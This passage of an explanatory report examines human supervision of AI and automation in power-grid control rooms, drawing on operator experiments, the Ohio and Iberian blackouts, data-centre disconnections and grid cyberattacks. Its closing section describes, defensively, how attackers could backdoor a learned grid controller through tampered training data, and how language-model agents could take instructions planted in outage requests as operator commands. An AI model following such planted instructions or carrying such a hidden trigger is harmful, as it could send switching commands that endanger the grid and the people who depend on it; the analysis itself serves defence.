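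Alternatively, a retailer can control its customers' batteries directly and assign different charging times to identical batteries. Hirth notes that this would prevent them from all charging in the same cheap hour. But it also puts thousands of devices under one company's software, so a single error can affect them all.

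## Can operators supervise automated decisions? Experiments and surveys

Home batteries and car chargers adjust their power without human approval, but in most control rooms a person still has to approve what machine-learning software recommends. The few published experiments with grid operators show that operators can learn to use such tools and that they ignore the ones they distrust. None of these experiments tested whether operators would notice deliberately wrong advice, so the best evidence on that comes from studies in flight simulators.

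### From alarm to action

An operator has to notice a problem, understand its cause, decide what to do and get it done. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, describe a typical case. Monitoring software warns that if a certain line failed, voltage nearby would fall to 80% of normal. Under the operations manual, the operator has 15 minutes to remove the danger. The operator traces the problem to a large load with no voltage support around it and finds no capacitors nearby. The closest generator is off but available, so the operator asks for it to be started. That is not enough, so some of the load also has to be cut off. The operator checks in a simulator that the plan creates no new problem, then coordinates it with everyone involved.

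Most of this work depends on experience. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that grid engineers explore solutions by hand and test them in simulations. They also have to pick out the important facts from many others. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) points out that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, and that control-room programs do little to connect their results.

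An operator who builds a plan step by step learns why the alternatives fail, but one who supervises software has to judge a finished plan without that knowledge. Checking that a plan works is usually easier than finding one, but it is hard to notice what the plan has left out. The operator also needs to know where the software is weak. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues call this a mental model of the AI, which operators need in addition to their mental model of the grid.

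### Automation bias, situation awareness and skill

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996 for the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of searching carefully for information. This tendency leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the software did not report it, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice.

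The engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1988 as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Automation can weaken it because people who only monitor a process take in less than people who control it. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people an expert system for a navigation task and then made the system fail. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

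Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the everyday work that keeps people in practice, yet they must still take over when something unusual happens. Suppose an operator solves 200 congestion problems a year by hand, and software then handles 95% of them. The operator now gets ten a year, probably the hardest ones.

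Grid operators must already be able to perform some important tasks that are so rare they may never come up in an entire career, according to Cassiadoro and colleagues. They also warn that repetitive tasks cause boredom, which raises the risk of error. This is a good reason to automate repetitive work, but watching software do it could be even more boring.

### Tests in control rooms

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has tested a tool called GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and recommends several ways to prevent congestion. Operators choose an option and arrange the switching themselves. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, in which each operator attempted 11 small tasks in the control room. Four completed every task without help, two had a question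 about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The average score for task success was 90 out of 100, but trust in AI tools scored 69.

Three of the operators then did larger tasks. They rated the tool 92 out of 100 for usability and reported a workload of zero. The researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent results in the first round, and they note that a more stressful situation might give different results.

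The study shows that operators could find their way around the tool, but it did not compare their decisions with and without it, so it does not show that the tool improved them. It also included no poor recommendations, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. Even if it had, eight operators would have been too few to establish how reliably operators catch errors. If each had caught one planted error, the true rate of missed errors could still have been as high as 31% at 95% confidence. Operators sometimes skipped the last step, opening the drawing that shows the exact switching actions, because they already knew what the actions were. An expert can reasonably do this, but an unexpected action could go unnoticed as a result.

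An experiment at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) did compare work with and without advice, but its only participant was an engineer with control-room experience. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, tested a prototype called ACAT, which uses a neural network to help recommend actions against dangerous outages. The engineer worked through seven scenarios on a simulated 118-bus grid, once with the recommendations and once without.

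The engineer often disregarded ACAT's advice and was slightly faster without ACAT, though the difference in speed was not statistically significant. The researchers also estimated mental effort from small variations in heart rate. Of the six scenarios they could analyse, effort was clearly higher with ACAT in three and clearly higher without it in one. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, but operators know substations by name, so the engineer had to translate each recommendation. Some recommendations also departed from normal practice.

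One person's experience with an early prototype is weak evidence about operators in general, but it shows how advice can add work. An operator who distrusts a recommendation has to assess it as well as solve the problem, within the same 15 minutes.

A more favourable result comes from nuclear power. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students, with backgrounds similar to those of new plant operators, used a decision-support system. Errors and decision time fell by 25%, and accuracy rose by 18%. Experienced operators might gain less, since they have less to learn from the system.

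Average results like these can also hide a new danger. Suppose an operator who makes the right decision in 90% of cases when working alone is given software that is right in 97% of cases, and starts to follow it every time. The operator's overall success rate rises to 97%, but it falls to zero in the 3% of cases where the software is wrong.

### What people do with wrong advice

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this situation in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that told them when to act. When the computer failed to report an event, the students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without one. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges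 were always right. The same group had earlier found both kinds of error among professional pilots, so experience does not remove the problem.

Grid operators may do better because they can simulate a recommendation before accepting it, which a pilot with a few seconds to respond cannot do. But the simulation, like a safety shield, can miss an error if it uses the same grid model as the software.

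Explanations, a popular remedy, can make matters worse. In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had online participants judge reviews and answer exam questions with AI advice. Explanations made the participants more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. GridOptions instead shows evidence for and against several options. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, this reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the software. This is plausible, but TenneT's test measured neither. After the ACAT experiment, Wenskovitch and colleagues suggested that transparency may not be enough to earn trust, and that developers should also improve the software's advice.

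Better evidence may come from AI4REALNET, a European research project whose partners include TenneT and the French operator RTE. The project has prepared 12 test scenarios, 62 performance measures, and methods for assessing operators' trust and workload. Some of its tests simulate equipment failures and cyberattacks. The project's progress report to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, describes these preparations but gives no results from tests with operators.

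### What operators use and what they refuse

The broadest survey comes from CIGRÉ, an international association of power-system engineers. In late 2022 and early 2023, its working group on machine learning in grid operation surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries, of whom 58 were system operators. It also questioned five operators and a vendor in more detail and reviewed published case studies. CIGRÉ's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* then concentrates on five uses, selected for their maturity and the industry's interest in them:

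- forecasting renewable output
- assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance
- managing alarms and helping to write reports
- inspecting equipment from images
- managing congestion

Only the last of these is mainly about choosing actions on the grid. CIGRÉ also points to the experience of financial markets and warns that when people oversee decisions less, they may understand less about the effects of the AI's actions. The survey covers what organisations use or plan to use, not how operators behave once they have a tool. It also predates the language-model agents that operators are now trying.

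Cassiadoro and colleagues list the conditions under which control-room staff accept a new tool. It has to solve a real problem accurately and unambiguously, present a clear message, and be available around the clock. Staff have to be able to take manual control if it fails. Cassiadoro and colleagues based the list on their decades of experience rather than a survey, but it fits what happened with ACAT, whose messages were unclear and whose advice sometimes conflicted with normal practice.

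In a questionnaire, eight TenneT operators reported little familiarity with AI tools. They were neutral about relying on them but positive about what the tools could do for their work. They disagreed about how much transparency they needed.

### How much a person can check

If the topology optimiser ToOp uses its full 15 minutes, German planners have about 30 of their 45 minutes left to review its output, and Belgian planners have less than 15 minutes.

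In one test case, 133 switching plans passed all the software's checks. A planner with 30 minutes could spend less than 14 seconds on each. Keeping only the best plan for each combination of lines opened and substations split leaves 11, which allows under three minutes each. The planner would therefore have to pick two or three and ignore the rest.

The planner also has to check short-circuit currents and stability, which the software leaves out. If these checks took eight minutes per plan, a German planner could check three plans in 24 minutes and have six minutes left to confirm that the grid data are right, consider how busy the control room will be and choose a plan. A Belgian planner could check only one plan and would have less than seven minutes for everything else, which is too little time to check another if the first failed.

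Nobody could check in that time whether the software had missed a much better plan. Missing one would waste money, which matters less than the blackout an unsafe plan could cause.

Faster software would give people more time for review. Westerbeck and colleagues note that ToOp could do most of its seven minutes of data loading before the final forecasts arrive. That alone could extend the Belgian review by almost half. The assistant described in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) produces recommendations in less than three seconds and leaves the final decision to the operator. Speed may therefore be a better argument for learned controllers here than it first appears.

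Operators also have to finish their review before the deadline. Mussi and colleagues describe the "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect in 20 minutes and switching takes five minutes to arrange, the operator has to decide within 15.

| Decision | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Switching plan, Germany | About 45 minutes, up to 15 of them for software | Study two or three plans |
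| Switching plan, Belgium | Under 30 minutes, up to 15 of them for software | Study one plan |
| Danger of voltage collapse | 15 minutes in the ACAT test manual | Find or check one solution and coordinate it |
| Dispatch | 5 minutes | Review exceptions |
| Frequency after a large station fails | About 2 seconds | Set limits in advance and review the response afterwards |

Dispatch lies between the extremes. A five-minute cycle produces 96 schedules in an eight-hour shift, each covering many power stations. An operator who spent one minute on each schedule would use a fifth of the shift and still could not look at most of the stations. Examining only the unusual changes makes more sense, but someone has to define "unusual" well.

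People cannot approve each decision when it is due within seconds, but they can set rules in advance for how much power a controller may add or remove, how much stored energy it must keep and when it must switch itself off. Such rules can work well, but Germany's 50.2 Hz problem showed that people have to revise them as the grid changes.

In some designs, operators apply their judgement before the software runs. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) listened to TenneT operators think aloud as they worked. A day ahead, the operators had plenty of time but uncertain forecasts, while close to real time they knew the problem but had to hurry. The researchers therefore suggest that operators explore several weather scenarios with the software a day ahead. In an emergency, operators would instead tell the software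 which region to search and how many minutes it may take, then choose from the results. The researchers have not yet tested whether this leads to better decisions.

### Is approval a safeguard or a formality?

Many researchers treat human approval as the main protection against bad advice. After interviews with people from grid operators, utilities, reliability organisations and software companies, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) call human oversight crucial in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*. The strongest argument for this view is that people have knowledge the software lacks. The engineer who tested ACAT recognised recommendations that did not fit normal practice, and staff of the German operators spotted work that the switching and redispatch program had not counted.

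Some evidence also suggests that experts can tell when a model is likely to go wrong. PNNL researchers trained an algorithm on data from the eastern North American grid and asked experts to help rate how far to trust its decisions. On average, the experts' ratings predicted aspects of the algorithm's behaviour that its own confidence scores did not, according to PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024). The article does not give the size of the improvement or how long the experts had to think.

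Sceptics reply that approval becomes a formality when people are busy or when the software is nearly always right. The flight experiments support them. To see the effect of workload, suppose an operator receives ten recommendations in a calm eight-hour shift and can spend ten minutes on each. During a storm, 60 arrive in two hours, which leaves two minutes for each even if the operator does nothing else. Distribution shift also makes the software more likely to be wrong during the storm.

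The sceptics have the better case when decisions are frequent or urgent. When a planner has half an hour to review a switching plan, approval can be a real safeguard, provided the planner has information the software lacks and feels free to reject the plan. A high approval rate is weak evidence of whether approval is working as a safeguard, because staff who accept 98% of recommendations may have excellent software or may have stopped checking.

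A grid operator could test how well its staff catch bad advice by mixing recommendations known to be wrong into training sessions and counting how many they reject. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 real recommendations are dangerous. If staff catch only 35% of these, as the students in the flight experiment did with wrong advice, 13 will reach the grid, compared with two if they catch 90%. The test should also count how often staff reject good advice, because rejecting 5% of the other 980 recommendations would mean losing 49 useful actions.

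## What investigations of blackouts and attacks show about automation

Experiments with planted errors can show how staff respond to bad advice, but only real failures show how people, software, relays and power stations behave together while a grid collapses. Official investigators have reconstructed several such failures, parts of them to the second. The automation followed fixed rules and settings that people had chosen, so none of these was a failure of AI. Much of the automation worked as designed. A learning controller would depend on the same meters, relays and power stations, so these cases are still some evidence of how it might help or do harm.

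### Ohio, 2003: an alarm program that stopped silently

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. The final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) puts the lost demand at 61,800 MW. The trouble began in northern Ohio, on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy. By 13:13 the utility's operator was worried about low voltage and asking for more reactive power, according to the task force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*. FirstEnergy's Eastlake power station then shut down unexpectedly.

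At about 14:14, the program that raised alarms and logged events in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working, but the operators' screens showed no sign of the failure. Measurements still arrived, but staff could find problems only by looking through the displays. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility telephoned about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's staff had received no alarm and did not know about it. Technicians later restarted the computers without checking with the operators that the alarms worked again.

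The grid was still within its limits shortly before 15:05, according to BTW Media's account of the official chronology. The first large line failed at 15:05:41, after touching a tree, and two more had failed by 15:42. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, which had no fault. The relay had measured a heavy current and a low voltage, a combination that its settings classified as a short circuit. The disconnection cut a main path into northern Ohio and set off the cascade (Shepard, 2003, *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*), which was over by 16:13.

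Operators had an hour between the first line failure and the cascade. FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by cutting off power to part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. The Task Force put the necessary cut at about 1,500 MW, or 2.4% of the demand that was eventually lost. But operators would not deliberately black out part of a city unless they knew that the grid was in danger.

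NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. That is a fair judgement about responsibility, since FirstEnergy had neglected tree trimming and had no good way to notice that its alarms had stopped working. But the alarm failure still matters a great deal for the design of control-room software, because staff took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy.

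The regional coordinator, which should have provided a second view, had a similar problem because its program for estimating the state of the grid failed to produce reliable results for much of the afternoon. An analyst corrected a data error but forgot to restart the program's automatic runs.

A separate learning program that read the raw measurements might have detected the falling voltages, simulated the loss of the next line and recommended cutting demand in Cleveland while there was time. Conventional software could have done most of this too. But if staff had come to rely on the learning program, its failure could have caused the same false confidence, as happened with the students in the flight experiment.

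A simple protection is to treat a lack of expected messages as a fault. If a control room normally receives 20 alarms an hour at random times, the chance of half an hour without any is about one in 22,000. A timer on another computer could alert operators long before then, and it could do the same if a program stopped producing recommendations.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: a collapse in 90 seconds

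On 28 April 2025, operators in Spain had little more than a minute to act, compared with an hour for the operators in Ohio. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts from system operators, regulators and regional centres, and the panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the most severe blackout on the European grid in over 20 years and the first of its kind. Excessive voltage, rather than a shortage of power, drove the blackout.

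The times and amounts below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a summary for the press; POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*; and Bialek's *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026).

| Time | Event | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power, voltage and frequency swing at 0.63 Hz, mainly within Iberia | |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Iberia swings against eastern Europe at about 0.2 Hz | |
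| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | about 500 MW |
| Same period | Smaller wind and solar units disconnect or reduce output | 208 MW |
| Same period | Net demand on local networks rises | about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the plants behind it | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
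| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts | |
| 12:33:21 | Relays disconnect the alternating-current lines to France | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects last | |

Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, which was all the demand each country was supplying, according to Digital Substation. Restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

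The oscillations had stopped by the time the plants began to disconnect, but they contributed indirectly to the blackout. Investigators traced the faster one to inverter controls in southern Spain, and Bialek attributes it to a single renewable plant. The slower one was a familiar pattern in which generators at opposite ends of Europe swing against each other. Operators calmed the oscillations with standard measures, reconnecting ten lines and reducing exports to France. These measures also left each line carrying less power, which tends to raise voltage.

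Bialek explains that a transmission line's voltage makes it produce reactive power at a nearly constant rate, while the line absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of its current. If the current halves, the absorption falls to a quarter, so the line produces more reactive power than it absorbs and pushes voltage up. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because voltage was low during parts of the oscillations. And they had switched the direct-current link to a fixed output, so it kept exporting power after Spain began to run short.

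Most Spanish renewable plants made the voltage less stable because they operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Suppose they absorbed 20 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) for every 100 MW they produced. The 500 MW cut in their output at 12:32 would then have removed 100 Mvar of absorption. Voltage rose, and the next plants disconnected, which removed their absorption too. The successive losses were 355, 727 and 928 MW.

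### Slow switches and wrong settings

The panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow. Operators in Spain connect and disconnect shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff could not decide on and carry out the remaining switching in time. According to Enlit World, the panel found that a substantial part of the reactors' capacity was available but unused as voltage rose. Bialek notes that about half the reactors in France can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly.

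Operators also could not see how serious the problem was, because they had no live display of the gap between the reactive power that the grid needed and what generators were supplying, according to pv magazine. Only ten conventional power stations were on duty to control voltage, fewer than usual, and another that the operator had requested did not connect in time. Several of the ten absorbed less reactive power than required. Under Spanish rules, stations were expected to match their target at least 75% of the time, so one could miss its target for six hours a day and still comply. Stations that fell short of the 75% faced no financial penalty.

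The panel also found that protection settings at many plants differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Some relays disconnected plants at voltages the plants were required to withstand, and some acted instantly instead of waiting for brief spikes to pass. Digital Substation reports at least ten non-compliant disconnections. According to Bialek, transmission voltages in Spain stayed below the 435-kilovolt (kV) limit until 12:33:18, so plants were disconnecting while the grid was still formally within its voltage limits.

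Even correct settings left little margin. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, compared with the usual European limit of 420 kV. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. An operator could therefore keep the grid within its limit and still reach the voltage at which some plants were allowed to disconnect.

The last defence, automatic load shedding, worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. Cutting off customers helps when generation is short, but here it also removed demand that was absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded, so voltage rose further. Bialek adds that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the final report's conclusion that more inertia would not have prevented it either.

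Computer checks had shown that the grid met the N-1 rule throughout the morning. Such checks assume that the remaining equipment stays connected unless the grid model includes a reason for it to disconnect. If the model contains the wrong relay settings, the simulation will show a plant still running when the real plant would disconnect.

### How many recommendations?

Press reports disagree about how many recommendations the panel made. Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* gives 17, Digital Substation gives 21, and ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) gives 22. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) gives 23 and says 13 of them concern root causes.

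POWER Magazine's itemized list supports PV Tech's figure. It has two amended recommendations from an earlier European incident, 11 new ones on root causes and ten on wider improvements. The total is 23, or 21 without the amended pair, which probably explains Digital Substation's figure.

Most of the technical fixes need no machine learning. The panel wants renewable plants to respond to voltage, shunt reactors to connect automatically, and grid operators to check protection settings. It also recommends better detection of oscillations and defence plans that react to rapid changes in voltage. ENTSO-E says the necessary technology is already available.

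Spain has started to make these changes. By May 2026, 14.5 GW of plant could follow instructions on voltage, including 6 GW of renewables, according to pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026). UKERC notes that the Spanish operator had identified the shortfall before the blackout and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

The panel did not assign blame, and responsibility remains disputed. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), responded that it had not failed and blamed incorrect disconnections and generators' poor voltage control. In April 2026 the Spanish competition and markets regulator opened investigations into both Red Eléctrica and large power companies. Bialek reported in August that the results were still unknown.

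### Would a learning controller have coped better in Spain?

Fast controllers inside the plants could probably have helped most. The voltage controllers described earlier, some of which have stability proofs, adjust reactive power from local measurements without waiting for a control room. But the important step is to let plants respond to voltage at all, and a fixed formula can do that. In Portugal, renewable plants larger than 1 MW already help to control voltage, and no generators disconnected there before 12:33:18. Portugal's grid differs from Spain's in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

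Before 12:32, control-room software that simulated each measure to damp the oscillations could have warned operators that reconnecting lines and reducing exports would raise voltage, and suggested reconnecting reactors at the same time. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so an optimiser run the day before might also have recommended scheduling more power stations.

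Software that runs every five minutes would have been nearly useless once the cascade began. Only 78 seconds passed between the first reductions in output and what the panel's coordinator called the point of no return, so such software would have had about a one in four chance of making even one decision in that time.

A learning controller could also have made the outcome worse. If it had trained on a model in which every plant stayed connected up to 435 kV, it could have learned to treat 430 kV as safe and to keep less reactive power in reserve to save money. A safety shield using the same model would not have blocked this. Training on past operation would not have corrected the error, because Europe had never had a blackout of this kind.

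Official incident classifications would also have been a poor training signal. Voltage in Spain exceeded 110% of normal for 16 seconds, but the European incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The oscillations did not count as violations either. A controller penalised only for recorded voltage violations in Spain would therefore have received no voltage penalty on the day the whole grid collapsed. The figures and classifications come from a section of the final report reproduced on a blog, in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

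Training a controller on such events would require better records. The panel could not explain most of the disconnections in the last second before the point of no return, and owners said they had no fault records for some of the earlier ones. Small solar systems were even harder to study because network companies could not see their output in real time.

### Data centres that disconnect together

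Demand can disappear as suddenly as generation. NERC's *Incident Review* describes how data centres in Virginia drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid within a minute and a half on 10 July 2024. At 19:00:23 a device that protects a 230 kV line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Relays disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Automatic equipment then tried to reconnect it, as designed, because most faults on overhead lines clear by themselves. This one did not, so each attempt caused another short circuit. In total there were six short circuits in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, and during them voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

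The data centres switched to their backup supplies to protect computers and cooling equipment. Many had a control scheme that counted voltage dips and moved the whole load to backup after a set number, typically three within a minute. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid, 84% of the total. It remained disconnected for hours because staff had to reconnect it manually.

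The line equipment repeatedly tried to restore supply, and the data centres disconnected after repeated dips. Each rule was sensible, but nobody had studied the two together. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that about 60 separate connection points each lost between 2 and 85 MW. No single loss would have looked dangerous. The German inverters' shared 50.2 Hz setting created the same hazard.

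This time the grid had enough margin to absorb the disconnection. Frequency rose to only 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitors, which supply reactive power. They had no warning of the disconnection and could not have prevented it.

A similar loss followed in February 2025. PJM, the regional system operator, puts it at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer gave 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, data centres drawing about 3,800 MW switched to backup power, the largest such event PJM has had (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*).

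The 2026 event came in two waves. A mechanical failure caused a fault on another 230 kV line, relays correctly disconnected the line, and 2,970 MW of data centres dropped off the grid. This raised voltage so much that another 1,099 MW disconnected, according to PJM. (The waves add up to slightly more than PJM's total.) Disconnections and high voltage also reinforced each other in Spain, but here the process stopped.

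PJM's control room reduced generation and brought the area's imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes; the standard allows 30. PJM was supplying almost 100,000 MW at the time, as part of the grid that covers eastern North America. On the smaller 50 Hz grid from the first example, losing 3,800 MW of demand would push frequency up at nearly 0.5 Hz per second.

Learning software could estimate how much demand is likely to disconnect after each possible fault, so that grid operators could keep enough plants able to reduce their output. But three large events are very few to learn from, so asking data centres for their settings would be more reliable. A controller trained in a simulator where demand follows a fixed series, as in Grid2Op, would not learn that demand can disconnect after a fault.

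Software inside a data centre could distinguish a harmless dip from a real loss of supply and return the load to the grid gradually. The flexible data centres in Phoenix and London reduced their load on request, but neither trial tested this. Their quickest reported response took tens of seconds, whereas these faults lasted about a twentieth of a second. A learned controller might make the problem worse if its reward covered only the computers and not the effect on the grid. Disconnecting early wears the batteries and burns some diesel, while staying connected risks crashing the computers, so the controller would learn to disconnect at the slightest disturbance.

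### From an alert to binding standards

Data centres did not have to follow NERC's reliability standards in any of these events, because the standards covered generators, grid owners and operators but not this kind of customer. NERC first issued recommendations and asked the industry for information. It then concluded that it needed a stronger, Level 3 alert to set out essential actions while it worked on binding rules, according to the American Public Power Association.

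NERC circulated a draft of that alert in April 2026. The actions cover how grid companies model, study, monitor and protect what NERC calls computational loads, which include data centres and cryptocurrency mines (NERC (2026)). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) describes the accompanying plan to make large computational loads register with NERC, so that standards could apply to them directly.

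On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest disconnection, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to meet its own timetable. NERC had to file its first standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027 (Meier, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Update for ERCOT LLWG*). The order itself placed no requirements on data centres (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*).

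By late summer, NERC (2026) had three new draft standards open for comment. CLO-001 covers connection studies and the data that grid models need, CLO-002 covers operating data and communications, and CLO-003 covers coordinating protection settings and recording disturbances. NERC (2026) also proposed two new categories of registered company, one for owners of computational loads and one for their operators.

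*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November 2026. PJM had said in August that NERC's first standards would not set a minimum for ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. NERC expects to address that in 2027. The first phase should therefore give operators more information about how data centres will behave, but it will not by itself prevent another event like the one in July.

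PJM compares the problem with an earlier one, in which wind and solar plants disconnected during minor disturbances because of sensitive inverter settings. It adopted voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019. Spain's experience with a lack of penalties suggests that voluntary rules are less effective than binding ones.

### Attacks in Ukraine and Poland

In the events described so far, equipment caused harm by accident, but attackers can also use automation to cause harm deliberately. On 23 December 2015, intruders took remote control of workstations at three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the SANS Institute and the industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC. The operators could see what was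 happening but had lost control of their computers. Staff restored supply by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

A year later, on 17 December 2016, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time the malicious software itself could send commands to substation equipment, as Cherepanov of the security company ESET describes in *Win32/Industroyer* (2017). Manual operation again allowed a quick recovery. A grid with more automation and fewer staff who can operate a substation by hand could take longer to recover.

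On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by the national response team CERT Polska, describes an attempt to destroy equipment and data rather than to extort money. Damage to control equipment cut communication between the farms and the network operator, but the farms kept producing electricity. The attack on the heat plant did not interrupt its supply.

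The Polish farms kept running because their local controls did not need constant instructions from a distant computer. Central software that relied on data from the farms would have stopped receiving it, even though the farms still affected the grid. Such software should use cautious assumptions when data is missing, but a controller trained only on complete data may not.

AI has since made attacks easier to carry out. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in attacks using automated tools and AI models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the techniques were familiar and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world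 since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Both warnings concern attackers who use AI, and neither is evidence that anyone has taken over an AI grid controller.

By contrast, the chair of ENTSO-E's board said that nothing in the findings on the Iberian blackout pointed to an attack, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

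### How an attacker could mislead a grid controller

In Ukraine, attackers sent harmful commands themselves. Attackers could instead cause an operator's own AI controller to issue such commands, which might be harder to notice because they would come from a trusted program through the usual channel.

False data can mislead a controller. Suppose a line is carrying 104% of its limit but the controller receives a reading of 90%. The controller leaves the line alone, or even sends it more power. Physical laws provide some protection, because readings from different places have to agree. If lines bring 240 MW into a substation and its customers draw 200 MW, the other 40 MW must be leaving somewhere. Control rooms already use such checks to find broken meters. They work less well against an intruder who falsifies several readings so that they agree. A measurement that reaches the control room by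 a separate route therefore gives more protection than another one on the same network.

A tampered model is harder to detect. Someone who can alter the training data, the simulator or the finished network could make a controller perform badly in one condition and normally in nearly all others. If that condition occurs in one of every 100,000 test cases, a test of 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of missing it. Formal verification could find the fault, but only if it covers that condition and the verified network is the one that later runs in the control room.

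Instructions planted in requests and documents can mislead the language-model agents that read them. For instance, an agent might treat a sentence in an outside company's outage request as a command from its operator. The agents at the California ISO read many outage requests every night. If an agent can only make recommendations, a reviewer may still catch a bad one, but if it can also edit line ratings or send switching commands, one misleading sentence could have physical consequences.

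In all three situations, a check that uses the same corrupted data or model as the controller will approve the harmful action. Limits that operate independently of the controller help more. A relay that measures current at the line doesn't depend on the control room's data, although its settings have to be right, as the blackouts in Spain and Ohio showed. Official security guidance for AI in infrastructure has begun to address these risks.

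### What case reports leave out

Investigators study blackouts, so their reports describe many failures of automation and few successes. Suppose a grid has 10,000 short circuits a year and relays handle all but ten correctly. If investigators examine only those ten, every report will list a relay among the causes. But without relays, any of the 10,000 short circuits could have destroyed equipment.

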